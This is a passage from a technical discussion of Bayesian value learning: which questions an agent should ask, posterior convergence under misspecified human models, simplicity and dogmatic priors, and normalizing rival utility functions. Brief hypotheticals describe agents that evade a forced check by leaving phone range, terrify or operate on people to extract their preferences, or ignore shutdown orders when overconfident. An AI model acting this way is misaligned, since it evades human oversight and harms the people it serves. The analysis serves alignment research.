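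Trying random actions doesn't help the drone learn which utility function is correct. A gambler who plays a random machine once in every 20 turns will eventually learn about all of them. But if the drone leaves the sandwich on the balcony once in every 20 deliveries, it gives up an expected 0.9 each time and learns nothing, because the owner never comments. To learn, the drone has to vary what it asks or observes.

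### Which questions should come first

An agent that is willing to ask questions still has to choose which ones. Soares's system asks about wind patterns long before it asks whether happy people need brains, and it may be following a rule that looks sensible, such as asking about whatever it is least sure of.

Suppose the system can either make animatronic figures or help real people. It gives a probability of 0.9 to "looking happy is enough", under which the figures score 10 and the people 8, and 0.1 to "brains are necessary", under which the figures score 0 and the people 8. It also gives equal probability to people preferring breezy or calm places, and matching their preference adds 0.1 to the score. By the usual measure of uncertainty, asking which places people prefer would resolve one bit, while asking whether brains are necessary would resolve about half a bit. If the system chooses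 the question that resolves the most uncertainty, it asks about wind.

Ranking the questions by value of information gives the opposite order. If the system doesn't ask about brains, it makes the figures, with an expected score of 9. If it asks, it makes the figures with probability 0.9 and helps the people with probability 0.1, so its expected score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8. The brain question is therefore worth 0.8. The wind question is worth only 0.05, since a guess would be right half the time.

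This ranking depends on the prior too. If "brains are necessary" has a probability of 0.001, asking about it is worth only 0.008, and the system goes back to asking about the wind. Soares points out that a system with a good enough model of people may already have the information to infer that they care more about brains than about wind, but getting it to use that information correctly is difficult. He also suggests studying how people learn concepts from very few examples, or looking for a simpler criterion for identifying the ambiguities that matter.

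Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues call this problem *inductive ambiguity identification* in their 2016 research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They want a system to detect when its training data leave the right answer badly underdetermined, and to consult a person only then. In their version of the tank parable, an army photographs Soviet tanks on a sunny day and American tanks on a cloudy one. A good system would detect that its training data included no American tanks in sunshine and ask for a label before classifying such a photo.

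A Bayesian classifier can do this automatically if it has a variable for how much brightness matters, because it will then be unsure how to classify a sunny picture of an American tank. Taylor and colleagues say that having the right variables is hard in practice. An *active learner* also looks for examples that its remaining hypotheses would label differently, so that each label rules some of them out.

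Li, Littman and Walsh introduced a stricter method in 2008 called KWIK, for "Knows What It Knows". A KWIK learner gives an answer only when all its plausible hypotheses agree, and otherwise reports that it doesn't know. A drone built this way would phone its owner before the first delivery, however inconvenient the call was, because its two candidate utility functions disagree about where to go. If it had 1,000 candidates that each predicted her answers with certainty, it would need at most 999 questions, since each answer would rule out at least one candidate.

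A KWIK learner avoids the mistake of the drone that never asks, but it doesn't prioritize its questions. It would stop to ask about wind whenever two plausible candidates disagreed about it. Its guarantees also require one of its hypotheses to be correct, and Taylor and colleagues report that efficient methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses. A variant that tolerates some violations of the correctness requirement may need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of features. If each feature doubled the number, 30 features would require over a billion labels.

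If no available question can remove an ambiguity, no rule for choosing questions will help. The system's actions can also create new ambiguities. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets disguising their tanks once they learn that the classifier is in use.

### Making the agent ask

Harrison and colleagues keep their seller from getting stuck by forcing it to experiment. Whenever the seller's belief comes close to the one at which learning stops, the seller must charge a different price chosen in advance. In simulations of the pricing example, with the best settings they tried, this method lost about 4 customers' worth of ideal profit in total over 2,000 customers. Another method, which forbids prices too close to 1, lost about 7. Both losses stay below a fixed limit however many customers arrive.

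The seller's experiments were a small sacrifice given the number of later sales, but the drone's phone call isn't. Forcing it to call lowers its expected utility over ten deliveries from 9.5 to 9. Designers who trust the prior have no reason to require the call, so the requirement is mainly useful as protection against an overconfident prior. If the true probability of "balcony" is q, never asking yields 10(1 − q) on average, so a forced call is worthwhile when q is above 0.1. But the drone still assigns "balcony" a probability of 0.05, so it would sacrifice up to 0.5 in expected utility to escape the requirement, perhaps by flying somewhere without a phone signal.

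Reducing the burden of each question, or spreading it over more decisions, avoids this conflict. If four drones serve the same owner and share what they learn, one answer improves 40 deliveries and is worth 2, so a drone will make the call voluntarily. Active querying also helps, because the agent learns more from each well-chosen question. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Daniel and colleagues added active learning to a system that trains robots from human ratings and got better results than with hand-coded reward functions. This is encouraging, but it concerns narrow tasks in which people can rate what a robot has just done.

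An agent with many decisions ahead of it may instead go too far to get an answer. For a million deliveries, the limit of 0.05n is 50,000, so the drone would give up the equivalent of up to 50,000 successful deliveries for a reliable answer. Even if every candidate utility function counted terrifying the owner as a loss of 100, the drone would do it if nothing gentler would get the truth out of her. If the candidates omitted her fear, terrifying her would count as no loss, and by Good's theorem the drone would have reason to do it.

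Taylor and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system told to do what a trusted human would have done performs brain surgery on that human to find out. Soares writes that a machine told only to cure cancer might kidnap human test subjects. An agent that studies people's values has the same reason to experiment on them, and the experiments that best distinguish between its candidate utility functions may put people in situations they would never choose.

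Designers could restrict the agent to approved kinds of question, such as asking a willing person about an imagined case. This protects people only if the agent can't get around the restriction, and it has reason to try whenever a forbidden experiment has a higher value of information than any approved question.

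## Whether the posterior converges to the intended utility function

An agent that keeps asking questions and observing collects a lot of evidence, and people often expect its posterior to "converge". They may mean any of four things by this.

| Claim | Conditions that secure it | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each candidate's probability settles at some value | The observations arise as the agent's prior and likelihood describe | A person's choices fit two rival candidates equally badly |
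| One candidate's probability approaches 1 | In addition, different candidates predict different histories for what the agent actually does | The woman has only one path to work |
| That candidate is the one the likelihood names as correct | It has a positive prior probability, and the likelihood gives the observations their true probabilities if it is correct | No candidate predicts how the person really chooses |
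| That candidate is the intended one | In addition, the designers' rule for what makes a candidate correct picks out the function they intend | An intruder writes from the office account |

The first claim follows from conservation of expected evidence, which makes a candidate's current probability equal to its expected value after the next observation. Mathematicians call such a quantity a *martingale*. Suppose the probability kept rising from 0.4 to 0.6 and falling back. A gambler could then keep buying bets on the candidate at 40 cents and selling them at 60, with an expected profit at prices the agent considers fair. Fair prices allow no expected profit, so the probability has to settle. The agent's own prior gives this convergence probability 1, but it isn't guaranteed if the observations come from a source that the agent has ruled out.

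### When the agent's model is right

The main favourable result is Doob's theorem, published in 1949 with barely a sketch of a proof. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the full proof. The theorem assumes that the correct utility function is drawn at random from the agent's prior, that each observation is an independent draw from the distribution the likelihood gives for that function, and that no two candidate utility functions give the same distribution. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the posterior concentrates on the correct candidate as observations accumulate.

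The posterior is a martingale, so it converges to the value it would have if the agent had seen the entire infinite sequence of observations. That sequence reveals how often each kind of observation occurs, which identifies the correct utility function because each candidate predicts different frequencies. The posterior probability of the correct utility function therefore converges to 1.

Critics object that the theorem covers only a set of candidates to which the prior gives probability 1. An agent that starts out certain of one candidate satisfies the theorem but stays wrong forever if another candidate is correct. Miller replies that a well-chosen prior makes the covered set very large. For a value learner with a finite list, it includes every candidate with a positive prior, however small. If the candidates form a continuous range, such as every possible weighting of speed against quiet,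 a prior spread over the whole range leaves exceptions with zero total volume. But nobody can tell from the theorem whether a particular weighting is an exception. If describing a candidate takes infinitely many numbers, the exceptions can be numerous even under a prior that looks sensible.

A value learner's observations are rarely independent draws from one distribution, because they depend on its actions and on earlier events. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example in which a theorem like Doob's fails for observations that are independent but have different distributions. Something similar could happen to the drone if its owner tires of questions. Suppose her first answer is right with probability 0.9, which is 0.4 better than chance, and each later answer has half the advantage of the one before. Every answer is still evidence, but if the drone starts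 from even odds, it can never get past about 47 to 1, even if all her answers agree.

### Correct predictions with the wrong utility function

Another favourable result does not require the data to be independent. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under a certain condition, two observers who start with different beliefs and see the same data will come to agree about the future. According to QuantEcon's lecture notes *Merging of Opinions*, the first observer must give positive probability to every event that the second considers possible. Their probabilities for all future events then become arbitrarily close, with probability 1 according to the second observer.

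The true source of the data can play the part of the second observer, in which case the first observer's predictions approach the truth. An agent meets the condition if its prior gives some weight w to the true environment, because it then gives any event at least w times its true probability. In QuantEcon's simulation, one observer starts by giving heads a probability of 0.11 and the other 0.89. After watching 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, both give heads a probability close to 0.65. Their largest disagreement about any event in the whole future has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. (Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover this coin, because a prior spread smoothly over all biases gives zero probability to a bias of exactly 65%. A different theorem does.)

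Merging applies to the future the agent will see. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) uses the merging theorem to show that a Bayesian agent's predictions about the results of its own policy converge to the truth. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that such an agent learns the value of the actions it takes but not of those it avoids.

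A value learner never observes utility, so it has less assurance even about the actions it takes. Two agents that disagree about why the woman takes the only path to work both predict her route perfectly from the first day. Because their predictions already agree, watching her route cannot settle their disagreement about what she wants.

### When no candidate fits

No simple human model is exactly right, so the misspecified case is the usual one. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior still ends up within a fixed set of candidates. That set contains the candidates closest to the true source of the data in *relative entropy*, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a similar result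 for models with infinitely many parameters. If p(o) is the true probability of an observation o, the relative entropy for a candidate U is

D(U) = Σ_o p(o) · ln( p(o) / P(o | U) )

Let D(U) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of observations to P(o | U). It is zero if P(o | U) matches the true probability of every observation o, and grows as the match gets worse. The prior sets only the initial log-odds for U₁ over U₂. When an observation arrives, Bayes' rule adds ln( P(o | U₁) / P(o | U₂) ) to them. This amount averages D(U₂) − D(U₁), so the log-odds drift steadily towards whichever candidate has the smaller D.

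Suppose a woman intends to eat salad but takes dessert 70% of the time. The agent has two candidates, "wants salad" and "wants dessert", and its human model says that people pick what they want 90% of the time and slip at random in the other 10%. Each dessert multiplies the odds for "wants dessert" by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each salad divides them by 9. On average, a choice therefore adds

0.7 × ln 9 − 0.3 × ln 9 = 0.4 × ln 9 ≈ 0.88

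to the log-odds. In 20 choices she typically takes 14 desserts and 6 salads, which multiplies the odds by 9⁸, or about 43 million. The relative entropies give the same drift, since D is about 1.03 for "wants salad" and 0.15 for "wants dessert".

An agent that started from even odds is now certain of the wrong utility function, and will order dessert for her. Twenty choices would leave it favouring salad only about 2% of the time. A strong prior gives little protection, because 16 choices would typically cancel prior odds of a million to one in favour of salad. An agent this certain may also ignore an order to shut down.

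The example stipulates that the person's intention is the standard, as designers might for somebody trying to change a habit. By that standard, the posterior satisfies the first two claims in the table and fails the last two. People who take dessert 70% of the time may often really want it, and nothing in this person's choices rules that out.

Misspecification can also stop the posterior from settling. If the woman took dessert exactly half the time, both candidates would be equally close to the truth. After 100 choices, one dish is typically ahead by about eight, so the agent again gives odds of tens of millions to one that she prefers it. But over a long enough series the lead keeps switching, and the agent alternates for ever between near certainty of one candidate and of the other. Berk's paper includes an example in which the posterior never converges in any sense. *Consistency a Posteriori*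 (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior does settle on a single point, without assuming that the model is right.

### When the agent's actions shape the evidence

The woman chose for herself while the agent watched. If the agent acts instead, its actions can affect which candidate is closest to the truth. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies such agents and notes that their actions sometimes never converge.

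Suppose a kitchen robot serves a man either soup or pasta. Under its model, he complains about 10% of the meals he wants and 90% of the meals he doesn't. In fact, he complains about 70% of meals, whatever they are. While the robot serves soup, his complaints push its posterior towards "wants pasta". When it switches to pasta, his complaints push the posterior back towards "wants soup", so the robot keeps switching forever.

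Now suppose he is easy-going and complains about 30% of meals, whatever they are. The robot counts each meal that passes without complaint as evidence that he wants the dish it just served. If it starts from even odds and serves soup first, then 70% of the time it ends up certain that he wants soup, and 30% of the time it ends up certain that he wants pasta, regardless of which he prefers.

People's behaviour may also change for reasons of their own. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier work on correcting human models assumes the person behaves the same way throughout. A learner that makes this assumption may wrongly conclude that a newcomer to a city who tries each restaurant once has a taste for variety.

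### Which errors in a human model do no harm

An agent whose model of human behaviour is wrong can still reach the right conclusion. If the woman took salad 80% of the time, the 90% model would be slightly wrong about her, but the agent would still conclude that she prefers salad. Skalse and Abate work out exactly which errors are harmless for a learner with unlimited data. The learner assumes that a rule f determines a person's behaviour from her reward function, but the actual rule is g. If her true reward function is R₂, her behaviour is g(R₂), and the learner arrives at some reward function R₁ for which f(R₁) = g(R₂). The error is harmless for a given purpose if R₁ and R₂ are always equivalent for that purpose.

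| What the learner assumes | Errors that still let it find the best policies | Errors that still let it rank all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | Any, if in every situation she takes each action sometimes and the optimal actions most often | A wrong noise level β |
| Maximizing reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |
| Perfect rationality | None | None; the ranking is usually out of reach even without errors |

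These conditions apply when the learner describes its environment correctly. A learner that models people as noisily rational can still find the best policy however often they make mistakes, and whether or not bad mistakes are rarer than mild ones, as long as they choose the best action more often than any other. For example, a woman who wants salad meets this condition if she takes dessert 45% of the time, but not if she takes it 70% of the time. The condition has to hold in every situation, though, and people with strong habits or temptations probably violate it in some.

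Assuming the wrong noise level only rescales the inferred reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the factor as the person's true β divided by the assumed β.

In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew how a person was irrational with learners that always assumed noisy rationality. Using the wrong model reduced a learner's performance by far more than performance varied between kinds of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person on a grid looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a small reward at the bottom because they can't see the larger one at the top. A learner that assumes they can see both concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. So an irrational person need not be hard to learn from if the learner knows how they are irrational.

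### How a tiny error can reverse a preference

One might hope that a model which is nearly right about behaviour would be nearly right about rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that this holds only if reward functions that are far apart always produce behaviour that is far apart. They also prove that no continuous human model has this property, by their measure of distance between reward functions. (A model is continuous if small changes in the reward cause only small changes in behaviour.)

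The problem arises when people have almost no preference between the options. With β = 1, someone who values salad at 0.01 and dessert at 0 picks salad 50.25% of the time, while someone with the opposite values picks it 49.75% of the time. If the learner's model is off by half a percentage point, it can infer the reverse of what the person wants. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof shows a problem only for reward functions very close to zero, which seem unlikely, and that designers could exclude these by setting a minimum reward size.

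This example also explains why Hong and colleagues could reach a more hopeful conclusion. They measure the squared difference between reward parameters, so values of 0.01 and −0.01 for salad are only 0.0004 apart. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores scale and puts the two functions as far apart as possible. The second measure seems more relevant to an agent that will maximize whatever it has learned, since such an agent pursues a weak preference as fully as a strong one.

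A mistake about discounting can do harm even when rewards are large. Suppose a woman gains 900 by stepping onto a road and loses 1,000 by leaving it one step later. With her discount factor of 0.9, the total is 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so she acts as if indifferent to taking the road. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.91 can explain the same behaviour by a gain of 910 and a loss of 1,000. With the correct factor, these inferred rewards make the road appear to be worth 910 − 900 = 10. If all the rewards were a hundred times larger, it would appear to be worth 1,000.

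Skalse and Abate prove that, for this reason, a mistake about the discount factor, however small, can produce an error of at least 0.5 on their scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two reward functions are nearly unrelated. The same is true of mistakes about how actions change the world. They find the result about discounting surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily and can't easily find out which one a person used. Like their results about new environments, these theorems concern the worst case, which a sensible prior may make very improbable.

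### Checking the model, slowing the updates and adding candidates

Designers who expect their human model to be wrong can compare its predictions with the data, make the agent update more slowly, or give it more candidates. The table shows how several candidates would fare with the woman who takes dessert 70% of the time.

| Candidate | Predicted share of desserts | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|
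| Wants salad, slips 10% of the time | 0.1 | 1.03 |
| Wants dessert, slips 10% of the time | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| No view about her wants, predicts a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Wants salad, gives in to temptation 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0 |
| Wants dessert, takes salad from guilt 30% of the time | 0.7 | 0 |

*Model checking* tests whether the leading candidate predicts the data well, not just better than its rivals. "Wants dessert" with 10% slips predicts about 10 salads in 100 choices, but the woman takes about 30. Under this candidate, the probability of 30 or more is roughly one in 40 million, so the check would reveal that something is wrong with the model, even though the posterior gives this candidate nearly all the probability. With only 20 choices, the probability of 6 or more salads is about 1%, which is less conclusive.

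But a check can detect only bad predictions, so a more accurate model of behaviour can leave the error about her values undetected. Suppose the designers had assumed a slip rate of 30% instead of 10%. "Wants dessert" would then predict 70% desserts, as observed, and would pass every test on these choices. The agent would still become certain of it, though more slowly, typically reaching odds of about 880 to 1 after 20 choices.

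*Tempered updating* raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P(U | o) ∝ P(o | U)^η · P(U)

With η = 0.1, the odds for dessert typically reach only about 6 to 1 after 20 choices. Tempering can also correct for evidence that the agent would otherwise count several times. For the man who buys, praises and asks for more of a useless drug because of one false belief, η = 1/3 makes the odds 10 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1. But tempering doesn't change which candidate the evidence favours, and after 200 choices the odds for dessert are again 43 million to 1. Tempering gives people more time to notice the mistake but doesn't detect it, and it slows learning just as much when the agent's model is good.

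Adding candidates can change what the posterior converges to. Suppose the designers add "wants salad, gives in to temptation" with a thousandth of the prior weight of "wants dessert, slips 10% of the time". The new candidate gains about 0.15 in log-odds over the dessert candidate with each choice and typically overtakes it after 45 choices. Even the coin toss would eventually overtake both original candidates, because it fits her behaviour better than either. The coin toss doesn't specify what she wants, so the designers would have to say what the agent should do if it came out ahead, such as stop and ask, and it would then work as an automatic model check.

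If the designers add both of the last two candidates in the table, the agent will predict her choices perfectly, but the odds between salad and dessert will stay where the prior put them. To change those odds, it needs another kind of evidence. Skalse and Abate recommend combining behaviour with other sources of data, evaluating learned reward functions carefully, and planning cautiously in case they are wrong. For example, the agent might learn that the woman asked the waiter before the meal not to bring the dessert menu. If somebody who wants salad would do this 50% of the time and somebody who wants dessert 1% of the time, one such request multiplies the odds in favour of salad by 50. Those two percentages are again part of a human model, and her choices at the table can't confirm them.

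## Choosing the candidates, their prior weights and their scales

Designers who add a candidate such as "wants salad, gives in to temptation" also have to choose its prior probability and the units of its utilities. If they don't think of this candidate, the agent will never consider it, whatever the woman does.

### Candidates that are missing

A utility function left out of the candidate set has a prior of zero, so no evidence can raise its probability. The agent therefore uses all the evidence to update its beliefs about the candidates in the set.

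*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm carrying a cup. A person wants the cup to stay close to the table and pushes the arm down, but none of the robot's candidates includes the distance to the table. Suppose it has two candidates, "keep the cup upright" and "keep away from the laptop", and gives a downward push a probability of 0.01 under the first and 0.02 under the second. Each push then doubles the odds in favour of the laptop goal. If the odds start even, after ten pushes they are about a thousand to one in favour of a goal that has nothing to do with what the person wants.

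Their remedy is to make the robot infer β, the reliability of the person's choices, together with the goal. If none of the candidates explains the pushes well, a low β will explain them better. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.1 that β = 0, which would mean the person pushes in one of eight directions at random. If β = 0, a downward push has a probability of 0.125, and after two of them the probability that β = 0 rises to 0.87. Random pushes carry no information about goals, so the robot mostly keeps its earlier opinion about the laptop. It can also treat the low β as a warning that it doesn't understand the person.

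Bobu and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm and call the results promising, though the tasks involved only motion planning and small sets of candidates. They also point out that if a wrong candidate explains the person's input fairly well, the robot mistakes a missing goal for slight noise. This mistake becomes more likely as the set of candidates grows, and only much more input can then reveal it.

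### A short list or every computable function

The robot's candidates form a *parameterized family*, meaning that they share a formula and differ only in the values of a few adjustable numbers. With three features and ten possible weights for each, there are 1,000 candidates, and a computer can check them all. With 20 features there are 10²⁰, so it has to approximate. In both cases, no candidate can give weight to a feature that the designers left out.

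At the other extreme, designers could include every utility function that a computer program can calculate. This set almost certainly contains a close match for the intended function, if there is one, but no computer can go through the whole set. The usual prior for such a set also depends on the length of each function's shortest description, which no program can calculate for every function. *PreDCA* is a forum post about Vanessa Kosoy's proposal for an AI that identifies its user and maximizes that user's utility function. A commenter there asks how anyone could run such a design on a physical computer, and the reply is that the AI would make increasingly well-informed guesses about the quantities it can't calculate.

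The main danger with a short list of candidates is that it omits the intended utility function. A larger set makes this less likely, but it also contains more candidates that the evidence can't tell apart, including reversed goals and "whatever she does is best". With the full set, countless candidates fit the observed behaviour as well as the intended function does, so which one the agent favours depends largely on the prior.

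### Weighting candidates by simplicity

Infinitely many candidates can't all have the same positive probability, because the total would exceed one. The usual solution is a *simplicity prior*, which weights utility functions as AIXI weights environments:

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U))

where K(U), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of U, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) points out an advantage of such priors for continuous ranges. A prior spread smoothly over all possible weightings of speed against quiet gives any exact weighting a probability of zero, but a simplicity prior gives a positive probability to every weighting that a program can compute.

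The length of a program depends on the programming language. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which uses a prior of this kind over possible universes, acknowledges that it replaces an arbitrary choice of prior with an arbitrary choice of language and encoding. By a standard theorem, if a translator between two languages takes at most c bits in either direction, switching between them changes the length of any description by at most about c bits. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that a change of language therefore adds only a constant to the number of errors in predicting a sequence.

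This is less reassuring for a value learner than for a sequence predictor, which can make up for a bad prior with later data. If two utility functions, such as a goal and its reversal, predict the same observations, no amount of data will remove any advantage the language gave one of them.

### When the intended function takes longer to describe

Another commenter on *PreDCA* objects that human values may take a long description, in which case simpler distortions of them would have higher prior probability. If U₁ is simpler than the intended function U₂, and an average person's behaviour scores about equally well under both, the agent will consider U₁ more probable.

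A utility function with a long description can overtake a shorter one after a modest number of labels. Suppose U₂ is 300 bits longer than U₁, so that it starts 2³⁰⁰ times less likely. A label that is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of the function it agrees with by 19, or about 4.2 bits. If people label 71 outcomes on which the two functions disagree, and every label agrees with U₂, then U₂ becomes more likely than U₁.

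But those labels have to cover cases where U₁ and U₂ assign different utilities, such as Soares's animatronic figures. The simplicity prior is therefore most harmful in the situations least familiar to people.

Designers could shorten the description by pointing to the values rather than spelling them out. "Whatever is in the envelope" is short, even if the envelope holds a thousand pages, but "whatever is in the latest message from the office account" is about as short. A simplicity prior would give the two similar weights, so the designers would have to decide for themselves which pointer they should use.

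### A prior that fixes what the agent does

Leike and Hutter show how much a bad choice of language can harm AIXI. AIXI usually uses a weighted mixture of all computable environments, with average rewards between 0 and 1. For any computable policy, such as "do nothing", they construct a *dogmatic prior* that makes AIXI follow it.

1. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever.
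2. Mix ν and ξ with weights in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small number. With ε = 0.1, ν has a weight of about 0.91 and ξ about 0.09. The mixture still gives every computable environment a positive probability.
3. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so the weights never change.
4. Departing from π earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most 0.09. If AIXI expects more than 0.1 from following π, it follows π.

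With such a prior, an AIXI agent playing slot machines can get stuck on any machine that pays something. An agent predicting a sequence of bits can end up getting only a third of them right, which is worse than guessing at random.

The language behind this prior needn't look very strange. With ε = 0.1, an ordinary program needs at most 4 extra bits to run in it. Translating in the other direction requires a description of π, but this can be short, as it is for the policy "do nothing". Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translations both to and from some reference language, but object that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference language. They also report that Markus Müller made a serious attempt in 2010 to find a natural choice of language for this purpose, and failed.

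An *indifference prior* makes all policies equally good for an agent that lives for m steps. Every program in the prior's language starts with m bits that scramble the agent's actions, so the agent expects the same rewards whatever it does. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a "Gödel prior", which stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

These results concern beliefs about environments, which a value learner also has, so a bad prior over environments could trap it in a similar way. A bad prior over utility functions can do the same on its own. Suppose the drone considers two candidate utility functions. The first scores a delivery by the street at 0.3 and one across the park at 1. The second agrees about the street but gives 0 to any history in which the drone leaves it. If the second has a probability of 0.9, crossing the park has an expected utility of only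 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the street, so the drone keeps to the street. It will stay there permanently if its flights along the street produce the same observations under both candidates.

In the discussion *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a commenter suggests giving AIXI a long learning phase in which an operator overrides its controls and forces it to try different outputs. AIXI would then see that it isn't being punished, and different priors should converge. This remedy doesn't work for the drone, because the drone never observes its utility. If an operator steers it across the park, it learns nothing about whether leaving the street was wrong. It has to learn this from a person, and that fails too if the second candidate also assigns 0 to any history in which the drone asks.

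### Averaging needs a common unit

The scale of a utility function is arbitrary for an agent that has only one, but it can decide what a value learner does.

Suppose one candidate has a probability of 0.9 and assigns a utility of 1 to act A and 0 to act B. The other has a probability of 0.1 and assigns 0 to A and 10 to B. The expected utility of A is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and that of B is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, so the agent chooses B, even though it considers the candidate that favors B unlikely. If the designers halve every utility in that candidate, the expected utility of B falls to 0.5 and the agent chooses A, although the candidate still represents the same preferences.

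Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, describe the same problem for an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right. If one theory's values are in "utils" and the other's are in "micro-utils", the second theory gets a million times more weight than it should.

Adding a constant to one candidate can change the agent's choices only if the learning process is riggable. For example, the child who knows what each parent will say would ask the father instead of the mother if the designers added 100 to the doctor function, because asking him would then be worth 101 instead of 1.

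Behaviour alone can't determine the unit of utility, because choices in the noisily rational model depend only on the product β · U. A utility difference of 1 with β = 1 gives the same choice probabilities as a difference of 10 with β = 0.1. If the designers set β = 1 for everyone, the inferred utilities would be larger for people who choose more consistently, and a decisive person's wishes would outweigh those of a hesitant person who cares just as much.

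Scale also affects how fast the agent learns. *MORAL* (2022) learns from people's preferences how to weigh several reward functions, and its likelihood depends on the size of the rewards. If the rewards are large, a single answer may eliminate much of the posterior. A difference of 1 in β · U makes the preferred option about 2.7 times as likely as the other, while a difference of 100 makes it about 10⁴³ times as likely. *MORAL* therefore divides each reward function by the size of the total reward that a policy trained on it earns.

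### Range and variance

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have looked for a general way to put rival theories on a common scale. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares several methods. *Range normalization* rescales the theories' utility functions so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for every function. *Variance normalization* rescales them so that the variance of the options' values is the same.

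The article's main example against range normalization is Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. The utilitarian theory's scale is bounded, running from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. The absolutist theory classes almost everything as either permitted or forbidden, so range normalization makes one lie as important as the whole utilitarian range. Saving her family is worth only a tiny fraction of that range. Range normalization therefore requires Sophie to tell the truth, and would do so even if her credence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%.

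The methods can disagree, as in this example with 100 options. A "rule" candidate assigns a utility of 1 to half of the options and 0 to the rest. An "outcome" candidate assigns 50 to the best option, −50 to the worst, 1 to 49 others and −1 to the remaining 49. The agent assigns probability 0.1 to the rule candidate and 0.9 to the outcome candidate. It must choose between an option that follows the rule but has an outcome utility of −1 and one that breaks the rule but has an outcome utility of 1.

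| Scaling | Difference by the rule | Difference by outcome | After weighting by probability | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 0.10 against 1.80 | Better outcome |
| Range | 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 against 0.018 | Keep the rule |
| Variance | 2 | 0.28 | 0.20 against 0.25 | Better outcome |

Two extreme options the agent may never face determine the outcome candidate's range, so they shrink all its differences between ordinary options. They also affect its variance, but less.

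The article tentatively favors variance normalization and gives two more formal arguments for it. The first treats each utility function as a point whose coordinates are the values it gives the options. A function that gives every option the same value has no influence on a decision, so a function's distance from the nearest such function can measure its influence. Ordinary straight-line distance gives variance normalization. Other distances give range normalization or a third method based on average distance from the median, and the article acknowledges that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right one. The second argument requires the same tiny increase in probability to produce the same expected improvement for every theory, judged by that theory's own standard. This also leads to variance normalization.

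Both methods need a list of options, and variance normalization also needs a weight for each option. Suppose the drone assigns a probability of 0.6 to speed and 0.4 to quiet, and uses range normalization to compare the fast and slow flights. Each candidate's range is the difference between its scores for the two flights, so the fast flight wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now add a route around the coast, which scores −60 for speed and 2 for quiet. The range for speed grows from 7 to 70, the fast flight's advantage drops from 0.6 to 0.06, and the drone chooses the slow flight because of a route it would never take. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post on related work, says that any method that avoids this dependence on irrelevant options must either let one utility function determine every choice or sometimes choose an option that every function ranks below another. The project behind the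 post found no normalization that was clearly best.

The article would fix the scales once, using the prior probabilities of all the decisions the agent might face. Rescaling separately for each decision is easier, but can lead the agent to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also treats every decision as equally important under every candidate. Ecoffet and Lehman's version uses the variance over situations that the agent meets under its own policy, so the agent's behavior affects the exchange rate between candidates.

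They also tried a voting method that gives each theory the same budget of votes and scales the votes by the theory's probability. This method needs no common unit, but it can ignore compromises. A drone using it could reject a route that scores 7 for both speed and quiet in favour of one that scores 10 for speed and 0 for quiet, because neither candidate utility function ranks the compromise first.

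The most serious objection to normalization is that some candidates have more at stake than others. Suppose the drone's owner has a severe peanut allergy with probability 0.1, in which case bringing peanuts scores −1,000, and likes peanuts with probability 0.9, in which case bringing them scores 1. Leaving them out scores 0 either way. The expected utility of bringing peanuts is −99.1. After range normalization it is −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, so the drone brings them. Yet both candidates describe the same woman, for whom an allergic reaction is much worse than a dull snack. Normalization seems reasonable for goals with no shared measure, but it discards essential information when the candidates already have one.

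### Utilities without an upper limit

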